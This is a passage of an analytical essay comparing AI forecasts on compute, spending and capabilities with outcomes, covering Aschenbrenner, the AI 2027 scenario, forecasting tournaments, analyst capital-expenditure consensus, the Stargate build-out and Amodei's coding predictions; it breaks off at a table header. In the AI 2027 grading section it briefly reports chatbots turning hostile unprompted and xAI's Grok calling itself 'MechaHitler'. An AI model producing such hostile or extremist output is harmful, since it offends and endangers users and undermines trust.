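Aschenbrenner's boldest claim, that models could do the work of AI researchers and engineers by 2027, can't be judged for another year. Even then it may be impossible to score, because he called it "strikingly plausible", which is not a probability and fits either outcome. *Situational Awareness* is firmer elsewhere ("We are on course for AGI by 2027"), but it also warns that the error bars are large. Developers could run out of training data, or unhobbling could stall at expert chatbots without producing AI co-workers.

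Aschenbrenner's record to date gives little support to the claim that forecasts of investment and compute proved more reliable than forecasts of capability. He did well on investment and on the one checkable capability forecast, but worse on the largest cluster.

### The inputs of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research. In March 2027, it has an AI that can do the work of its best programmer. By August it has one that matches its best researcher at every research task, and by December it has one that is much better than any human at every cognitive task.

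Dean's supplement contains the compute figures behind the story. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 and higher production 1.65. He thought the limits on production would be packaging, which connects a processor to its memory, and the making of the memory itself.

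Dean's forecast of tenfold growth was probably too low. At Emberson's estimated rate of 3.3-fold a year, the stock would grow about 27-fold over the same period. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two count, since Dean's figures for 2023 to 2025 also grow more slowly than Emberson's.

The forecasts for the leading company in 2026 were close. The scenario has OpenBrain spending $40 billion on compute and needing 6 gigawatts at its peak. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion. He also said this was triple the 2025 figure, which implies about $17 billion for that year, compared with Dean's $16 billion. The outside forecasts mentioned above put OpenAI's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

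These company-level figures also depended on forecasts of capability. Dean warned that his sections on costs, revenue and power relied heavily on the scenario's rapid capability gains. OpenAI spent more than the scenario's company even though, in the team's later judgment, capabilities in 2025 arrived later than the scenario predicted. Investors were evidently willing to pay for chips even when capabilities fell behind the scenario's dates.

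Dean forecast that the leading company's largest training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. He estimated OpenAI's big run of 2024 at about 3 × 10²⁶. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, with wide uncertainty, that nobody had substantially exceeded GPT-4.5. If that is right, the forecast for February 2026 was more than ten times too high, a larger error than any in the scenario's spending or power figures. The chips existed, but Dean had assumed that the company would keep using about 40% of them for training and put much of that into a single model.

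### How the team graded itself

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, then averaged the multipliers within and across categories. Progress came to 58–66% of the forecast pace, depending on the type of average, and the team settled on roughly 65%.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
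|---|---|---|
| Compute | Various figures | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest run |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 of the forecast pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 | Behind pace at the end of 2025 |

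Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives a higher figure (mean 75%, median 84%) because seven of the 15 concern compute. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considered compute a less central sign of progress than what models can do.

If the seven compute predictions averaged 1.0, meaning exactly on schedule, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to give a mean of 0.75. If compute averaged 0.9, the others averaged 0.62. In both cases, this rough comparison shows that results lagged the team's forecasts much more than inputs did, which is the pattern the usual claim describes.

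However, short periods exaggerate the gap. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that a company would reach $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months, so its pace was about 0.33 times the predicted pace. If a prediction for 20 months ahead also came true four months late, the ratio would be 0.83.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix, raises the same difficulty. AI 2027 forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% within a few months, but it rose by only 2.5 points, a fifth of the forecast gain. The forecast was also a real miss, because the best score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

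Time horizon has two results because the graph that the team published in April 2025 contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph forecast, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fair score for the forecast as published, though 1.04 is better evidence of how good the underlying model was.

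Even a correct forecast of time horizons would not determine when a superhuman coder arrives. In the team's original model, a path that leads to one in March 2027 passes through a horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. In its newer model, a path at the same speed passes through about a working year, roughly 17 times as long. Either horizon could therefore count as on schedule, depending on the model. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one does.

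The team also graded the story's descriptions and judged most of them on pace. AI agents that order food or manage a budget appeared in mid-2025, but few people used them. Coding agents did better. The race among the top American companies was closer than in the story, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine. The team had expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, in which chatbots turned hostile without prompting, but in July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team left open whether this counted, because users had partly provoked it.

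Such grades are almost inevitably lenient, because the forecasters decide what the spirit of their own predictions was. The AI Futures Project admits that some of the descriptions were already true when the scenario came out. One reader objected that the team had predicted companies would "frequently" update their models without ever defining the word.

### From behind schedule to ahead

The scenario puts the steps from full automation of coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, they would come between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

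This estimate later changed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues used a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. All of the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027.

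So on the measure that matters most to the story, the assessment changed in nine months from reality being behind the scenario to reality being ahead of it. Some of that change is real, but the measurement is also very loose, a problem that capital expenditure doesn't have. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3. With 80% of it due to AI, that becomes about 1.2 to 2.5. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026, and since algorithms account for about half of all progress, the overall speed-up is roughly 1.45. METR's range is therefore consistent with reality being anywhere from behind the scenario to far ahead of it.

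AI 2027 was also unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts, the public and forecasters with strong records had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Compared with those forecasts, AI 2027 was still a fairly good guide, even though progress in its first year was only 65% as fast as it had predicted.

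### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* says it got many things wrong but calls it surprisingly successful. It credits him with predicting $100 million training runs, sweeping export controls on AI chips, models that reason in written steps, and the use of more computation for each answer.

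The first is an input forecast and the second concerns policy. The other two concern how AI systems would work, which is closer to capability, and they are impressive because Cotra's framework from the year before did not allow for such changes of method. None of the four predicts how well a system would do at a particular task by a particular date. The forecaster's own team also chose this list of hits, and readers cannot calculate a success rate without a matching list of misses.

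### What a scenario can test

*AI 2027* was not its team's central forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been the most likely single year for human-level general AI when the scenario came out, but that its members' medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be early even when the chance of a later arrival is well above half, because the probability peaks in the near future and then declines slowly over decades.

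In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 0.65 of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. Someone who thought in April 2025 that the scenario was the most likely story, but whose median date for the superhuman coder was a year later, would have expected the progress seen in the first year.

It also biases the comparison between inputs and capabilities. Dean described his forecasts of chip production and ownership as largely independent of the scenario, so these were ordinary best guesses. The capability milestones had to fit a story in which everything happens by the end of 2027, which is faster than the team expected. So some of the gap between compute, which was on schedule, and capabilities, which advanced at half to two-thirds of the scheduled pace, was built into the forecasts, though it is hard to say how much. But the SWE-bench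 forecast missed even though it covered only the next few months, when the story had barely begun to accelerate.

A scenario commits the forecaster to details that a bare date leaves out, and readers can check whether events are happening in roughly the order and at roughly the speed it describes. It gives no probabilities for those details, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. Its 15 predictions also aren't 15 separate tests, because they depend on each other. If AI is slow to become useful for programming, then research speeds up less, customers pay less and companies are worth less, so one error makes four predictions wrong.

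AI 2027 bases its forecast for the years up to 2026 mostly on extending trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, and its team expected those years to be easier to predict. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, which the team considered much less predictable. They thought the steps from there to superintelligence could plausibly take a fifth as long as in the scenario or five times as long. Nearly all the predictions graded so far are about the years up to 2026.

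## Forecasting tournaments and surveys

Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team chose which quantities to forecast. In a tournament or survey, the organisers choose the questions and usually fix the resolution rules in advance, and many people answer the same questions. They give their best guesses, which don't have to fit a story.

Four tournaments and surveys have enough resolved questions about AI to compare. Two come from the forecasting website Metaculus. Open Philanthropy commissioned the earlier one in 2019, and Prieto (2023) analysed it in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes the later one, which covers long-run trends in technology, health and society. The other two are the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and AI Digest's survey at the start of 2025.

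| Study | Forecasters | Horizon of the forecasts resolved so far | Input forecasts | Capability forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Progress Tournament | 25–100 per question | Six months to about three years | Too high | Too low |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | Two to three years | Much too low | Much too low |
| Forecasting Our World in Data | About 20 professionals, plus the public | One and three years | Training compute too low, investment mixed | None |
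| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers | One year | None | Mostly close |

Only the first two studies had the same people forecast both inputs and capabilities. Neither shows the usual pattern of reliable input forecasts and unreliable capability forecasts.

### The cost of the largest training run

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts on existential risk argued in teams and could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 30 superforecasters predicted how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

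The tournament forecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2024 was $35 million, which Hadshar found was already too low in 2023. GPT-4 was probably the run that exceeded it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the tournament ended, but nobody outside the company could have looked up the cost at the time.

The longer-range forecasts were even further off. The superforecasters' medians imply that after 2024 spending would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. If the $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, spending passed their 2050 figure 25 years early. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but much closer.

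According to Hadshar, many forecasters started from their estimate of current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Teams with low forecasts argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. The second argument assumes that developers would keep the savings, but they spent them on more computation. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, so discussion made their forecasts on this question less accurate.

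The superforecasters were also too pessimistic about the price of compute. They expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the current figure was already outside the 90% confidence interval around their median. Some had relied on outdated data and unknowingly predicted that the cheapest computation would cost more in the future than it already did.

Forecasters came closer on a separate Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which had several target dates. For the first date to resolve, their median was $128 million and the result was $178 million, within the range they considered about 50% likely ($60 million to $214 million). However, Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts until a question closes, so these forecasters may not have had to look far ahead. Even this result is five times the superforecasters' forecast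 of $35 million.

### The compute in the largest run

Metaculus opened the questions for *Forecasting Our World in Data* in October 2022 and published the forecasts in February 2023. About 20 professionals, all from the most accurate 2% of the site's forecasters, answered 20 questions. The public could answer those and ten more, and an average of 19 people answered each one. Everyone gave figures for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. None of the questions were about what AI would be able to do.

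A language model read the medians below from charts published by Metaculus. They fit the written summary, in which forecasters expected the compute of the largest run to double about every 10 months. The medians in the table imply a doubling time of 10 months for the public forecasts and 11 months for the professional ones.

| Quantity | Professionals' median | Public median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
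| Largest training run by 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Largest training run by 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Fastest supercomputer in 2025 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Investment in AI companies in 2023 (2021 dollars) | $195 billion | $282 billion | $168 billion |
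| Investment in AI companies in 2025 (2021 dollars) | $340 billion | $489 billion | About $490 billion |

The 2023 result is the usual estimate for GPT-4, which is rough. If it is correct, the professionals' median for the end of 2023 was a third of what OpenAI had already used by August 2022, two months before the questions opened. As with the $35 million, part of the error was in judging the present, because developers kept their largest runs secret.

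The gap had widened by 2025. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly 8 times the public median and 17 times the professionals'. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the public forecast was about 15 months behind and the professional one about 21 months behind. These lags look less extreme than the multiples, but they are still large errors for a three-year forecast.

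Secrecy does not explain all of this error. Hadshar mentions an analysis, available at the time, that put the doubling time at about six months. If the public forecasters had kept their figure for 2023 and applied that rate, their forecast for 2025 would have been 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, too low by a factor of 2.4 instead of 7.6. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of their error came from expecting growth to slow. Metaculus reports that the forecasters saw no sign of a slowdown yet, but worried about how hard it would be to scale up by many more orders of magnitude.

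The professionals did worse than the public on training compute, even though Metaculus had picked them for their accuracy. Perhaps people with good records on ordinary questions have learned that dramatic change is rarer than it seems. That assumption helps when forecasting world population or nuclear stockpiles, but it hurts when forecasting a quantity that grows fivefold a year.

### Supercomputers and investment

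Some input forecasts were too high. Both groups at Metaculus expected the fastest machine in the official supercomputer ranking to be more than twice as fast in 2025 as it turned out to be. They thought competition in AI would bring more money into supercomputers. A lot of money did go into computing, but mostly into private clusters whose owners don't enter them in the ranking.

The AI Progress Tournament had a similar problem. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved, and Prieto checked where each result fell within the range of outcomes forecasters had considered possible. If the forecasts were unbiased, the results would be spread evenly across that range. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, which fell too near the top, and overestimated compute and the number of research papers, which fell too near the bottom. These errors cancelled, so the tournament as a whole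 showed no bias.

This is the clearest case of inputs and capabilities going in opposite directions, but "compute" here means the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips and the combined speed of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers. Prieto points out that most of those supercomputers run scientific simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics chips at all. Forecasters can therefore overestimate the supercomputers' speed and still underestimate the size of AI training runs.

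The tournament's forecasts weren't very accurate overall, either. Metaculus grades numerical forecasts with a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. Despite cash prizes, the tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far off. The result was more likely to fall in the part of the range they had given a 10% chance than in the part just above it, which they had given a 40% chance.

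Investment has a more complicated record. The later tournament seems to have used Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which counts mergers, private investment, public offerings and minority stakes in privately held AI companies. It leaves out what companies spend on their own research and data centres, including the hundreds of billions of dollars that Microsoft, Amazon and others put into buildings and chips.

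Forecasters knew from Good Judgment Open (2023) and similar sources that the total for 2021 was $176 billion. A sidebar to another Metaculus question, Anthony's *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (2018), gives the 2023 total as $168 billion. The professionals, who were more cautious, overestimated that figure by 16%, while the public overestimated it by 68%.

Investment then more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* gives the total as $582 billion, or about $490 billion in 2021 dollars, as US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025. The public median forecast was $489 billion.

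Forecasters rarely get a figure like this so nearly right three years ahead, but they were partly lucky. The public medians rise by about 30% a year from 2021, whereas real investment had fallen slightly by 2023 and then almost tripled in two years. The Metaculus forecasters did worse when they had more information, later estimating $634 billion for 2025, which was almost 30% too high.

### Benchmarks two to three years ahead

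Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including four about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Test | What it consists of | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
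|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance, which AI reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probabilities in the superforecasters' column multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that greatly overstates how wrong they were, because the four outcomes are closely related. A model that is better at reasoning will do better on all of them. It is fairer to say the superforecasters made one large mistake about the general speed of progress, which affected all four forecasts.

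The tournament's superforecasters made much the same mistake about inputs. People who expected the largest training run to cost $35 million had little reason to expect a gold medal at the Olympiad, so the two kinds of error may share a cause. A forecaster who predicted spending correctly might still have been wrong about test scores, but this tournament can't show that because its superforecasters got both wrong.

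The superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but machines removed only 0.01 million tonnes. The experts were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well.

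The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. These comparisons include questions on weapons and climate, where things change slowly, so they don't show that predicting no change works for AI, and it would have done very badly on the benchmarks.

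A smaller contest had produced a similar surprise a year earlier. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on MATH and MMLU for the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, they expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The results were about 50% and 68%. The surprise on MATH came from a single model, Google's Minerva, published days before the deadline. If Google had published it a week later, the 2022 forecast would have looked far better and the 2023 forecast would have failed instead.

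Minerva had been public for four months when participants in the 2022 tournament made their final forecasts, but they still gave low probabilities to the scores that later models reached.

### Benchmarks one year ahead

By the time of AI Digest's survey, forecasters had seen several years of rapid improvement. They predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The last column of the table gives the pace multiplier. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and where o3 raised the starting score, the multiplier uses the higher score.

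| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
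| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The average pace is about 1.15, so progress was slightly faster than the respondents expected. Two of the five medians were almost exactly right. Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval, a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For the benchmarks, these intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, although fewer than half of the respondents gave one. This good calibration suggests that at least some people can forecast capabilities.

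The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks, because the combined median mixed forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were slightly too high. Epoch AI reports that the median of the answers given before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those given afterwards was about 10% above it. The announcement had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. More time to observe progress did not necessarily improve forecasts either. In May 2025, the Epoch AI analyst who later wrote up the survey still expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%.

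Respondents gave two main reasons for their low forecasts on Cybench. Some considered the benchmark hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

Some of the results are also hard to interpret. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of its seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested some possibly stronger models. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the models took a somewhat different test from the one the forecasters had considered.

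A percentage score also limits how wrong a forecaster can be, so nobody can miss a benchmark by a factor of 17, as the Metaculus professionals did with training compute. The errors look larger when measured by the problems that models still failed. Respondents expected models to fail 38% of Cybench problems, but the models failed 18%, an error of more than a factor of two. On SWE-bench Verified, models failed 19% of the problems instead of the expected 12%, a factor of 1.6. These errors are still much smaller than those on training compute, but the forecasts also covered only a third as much time.

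Steinhardt's forecasters failed to predict benchmark results less than a year ahead, and Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead did worse than those less than a year ahead. These results don't support the conclusion that benchmark forecasts work at one year and fail at three.

Who the respondents were may matter more than the forecast horizon. AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and on X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Cotra came third in the survey, despite her large error on algorithmic progress in 2020. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. By contrast, the superforecasters of 2022 gave a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070.

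Within AI Digest's survey, though, beliefs about the distant future made little difference to accuracy. People who expected such machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected them later. The group with later dates was only slightly more accurate, and the difference could easily be chance. So a sceptical outlook alone may not explain the errors of 2022. Respondents in 2025 had also seen GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, and comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of having seen them from the effect of who took part.

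### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same respondents' impact forecasts were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% credible intervals contained the result, the worst rate in the survey. A few months later, *AI 2027* came much closer, with a forecast of $18 billion for its leading company alone.

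Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion.

By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The result was around 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that people gave the question little thought and picked a small round number, but some respondents predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to draw much more attention.

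They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Biology accounts for most of that. Many respondents thought models would not help an expert develop a truly new threat, and they may have been right. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving enough help to someone with basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

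## Forecasts by financial analysts, investors and company executives

Executives' spending forecasts for 2026 were somewhat too low, while analysts' forecasts were far too low three years in a row, even though both groups were well placed to forecast spending. Executives decide how much their companies spend, whereas the people who answered tournament questions couldn't affect the results. Analysts question executives about their plans every quarter.

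### Analysts kept expecting a slowdown

A consensus estimate is the average of the forecasts that Wall Street analysts publish. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies would grow by roughly 20% that year. Spending grew by more than 50% in both years. The consensus for 2026 spending was $527 billion in December 2025, up from $465 billion about two months earlier.

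The results below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The consensus figures for 2024 and 2025 are approximate, because they apply 20% growth to the previous year's total. The 2026 result is an estimate for the full year. The last column is a mechanical forecast that repeats the previous year's growth rate.

| Year | Consensus at the start | Result | Result above consensus by | Forecast from repeating last year's growth |
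|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $185 billion | $241 billion | 30% | $149 billion |
| 2025 | $289 billion | $416 billion | 44% | $377 billion |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $777 billion | 47% | $718 billion |

The forecast of 20% growth for 2024 was in line with the trend, since spending had grown by about 17% a year since 2020 and had fallen slightly in 2023. The later errors are harder to excuse, because spending grew by 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, and each time analysts expected growth to fall back below 30% the following year. The mechanical rule would have come within about 10% of the result in both 2025 and 2026, although it would have done worse than the analysts in 2024.

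In December 2025, analysts expected year-on-year growth in capital expenditure to slow from 75% in the latest quarter to 25% by the end of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports growth of 84% for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026.

Goldman Sachs researchers had noticed that consensus forecasts tended to be too low. Comparing the AI boom with earlier technology booms, they estimated that investment in 2026 could exceed the consensus by up to $200 billion, for a total of about $727 billion. That figure, the top of their range, was within 7% of the result.

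### What the companies told investors

Companies also publish guidance, which is a forecast of their own results. Fitzgerald tracked how it changed during 2026.

| Company | Guidance in January 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | +10% |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | +11% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | +12% |
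| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | – |

The three companies that issued their own guidance in January later raised their combined midpoint by 11%, so their first figures were too low, but by much less than the consensus. The comparison favours the companies, because they published their guidance at least a month after the December consensus and knew what they had ordered.

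The October figures could still prove too high. Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance, up from $35 billion in the third. Microsoft had already lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Stargate on paper and in Texas

Announcements of particular projects have been less reliable than guidance, which covers everything a company plans to spend in a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a venture with the investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and others. The venture intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years and to start deploying $100 billion "immediately".

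The first site is in Abilene, Texas. Its developer, Crusoe (2025), published a schedule in March 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks progress from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Buildings | Crusoe's schedule | In operation, by Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Power connected in the first half of 2025 | September and December 2025 |
| 3 to 8 | Construction finished in mid-2026 | May, September and November 2026, two at a time |

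Some of the delay depends on how completion is defined, since a finished building still needs its chips installed and tested. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also found that buildings 3 and 4 had missed the March 2026 date in their permits. If the target for the whole campus was mid-2026, Crusoe needed about 19 months instead of 15, or roughly 0.8 times the planned pace.

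Even outside trackers have trouble determining how much capacity is running. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. A post by Oracle then implied about half that, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction. The November date for the last two buildings is extrapolated from how long an earlier one took.

If that date is right, Abilene now holds about 1,019,000 H100 equivalents and cost $31.2 billion. That matches the largest cluster Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026, provided all eight buildings can run a single job together. Crusoe's announcement described a single network within each building, and each building would hold only about 127,000 H100 equivalents.

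The other sites are much further behind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* list no computing power online at the next two Texas sites in July 2026. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas permitted the full gas plant for the Shackelford site only in November. Almost half of the four years has passed, and the finished campus represents about 6% of the promised $500 billion, though the share invested is higher because the partners have also spent money on unfinished sites. Epoch AI expected most of the remaining sites to be complete at the end of 2028, just inside the deadline.

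OpenAI has kept announcing more data center capacity. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. A month later, Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for 20–30 megawatt sites to use while their much larger ones were being built.

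The delays had little effect on total investment. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took the capacity. Cleanview estimates that Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much. A forecast of a gigawatt site in 2026 would therefore have been right unless it named OpenAI as the first to have one.

Spending can also rise because prices rise. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its buildings, including their gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt before any chips. The usual figure for an empty data centre is $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Spending can therefore match or exceed a forecast even if less computing capacity is built than expected.

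### A trillion dollars and a sceptic

Some forecasters expected heavy spending on AI but doubted that the results would justify it. A Goldman Sachs report covered by Data Center Dynamics in 2024 forecast $1 trillion of spending on data centres, chips and electricity. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve and warned that its costs were not guaranteed to fall.

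The spending forecast held up. According to Vanguard's figures, the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure for 2024 to 2026 totals about $1.4 trillion, although not all of it is for AI.

Covello's worry about costs looks wrong in one sense, because a given level of capability has kept getting cheaper, even though total bills have risen. His larger question, whether the spending will pay off, remains open because AI companies' revenue in spring 2026 was still small compared with that year's investment.

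### Amodei on costs and on code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (recorded on 10 March 2025) that he and his colleagues had expected models to keep improving even when they cost "100 million, a billion, $10 billion to train, which now we're getting to". He also said that the amount companies were willing to spend was rising "something like 10X a year".

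Both of Amodei's figures look high if he meant single training runs, given the estimates of $400 million for GPT-4.5 and 2.5-fold annual growth in spending. A training run of even 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would cost only about $110 million at the example campus in the first section. But he may also have been counting experiments and failed attempts, since he said in the same interview that American companies spent billions on the research around a model.

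His best-known capability forecast came later in the conversation. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" in a photo caption, which said he had predicted that AI would be writing all code within a year.

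The deadline was therefore September 2025 at the latest. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The natural reading is code in general, but most of the later evidence concerns only Anthropic.

| Date | Claim about Anthropic's code | Source |
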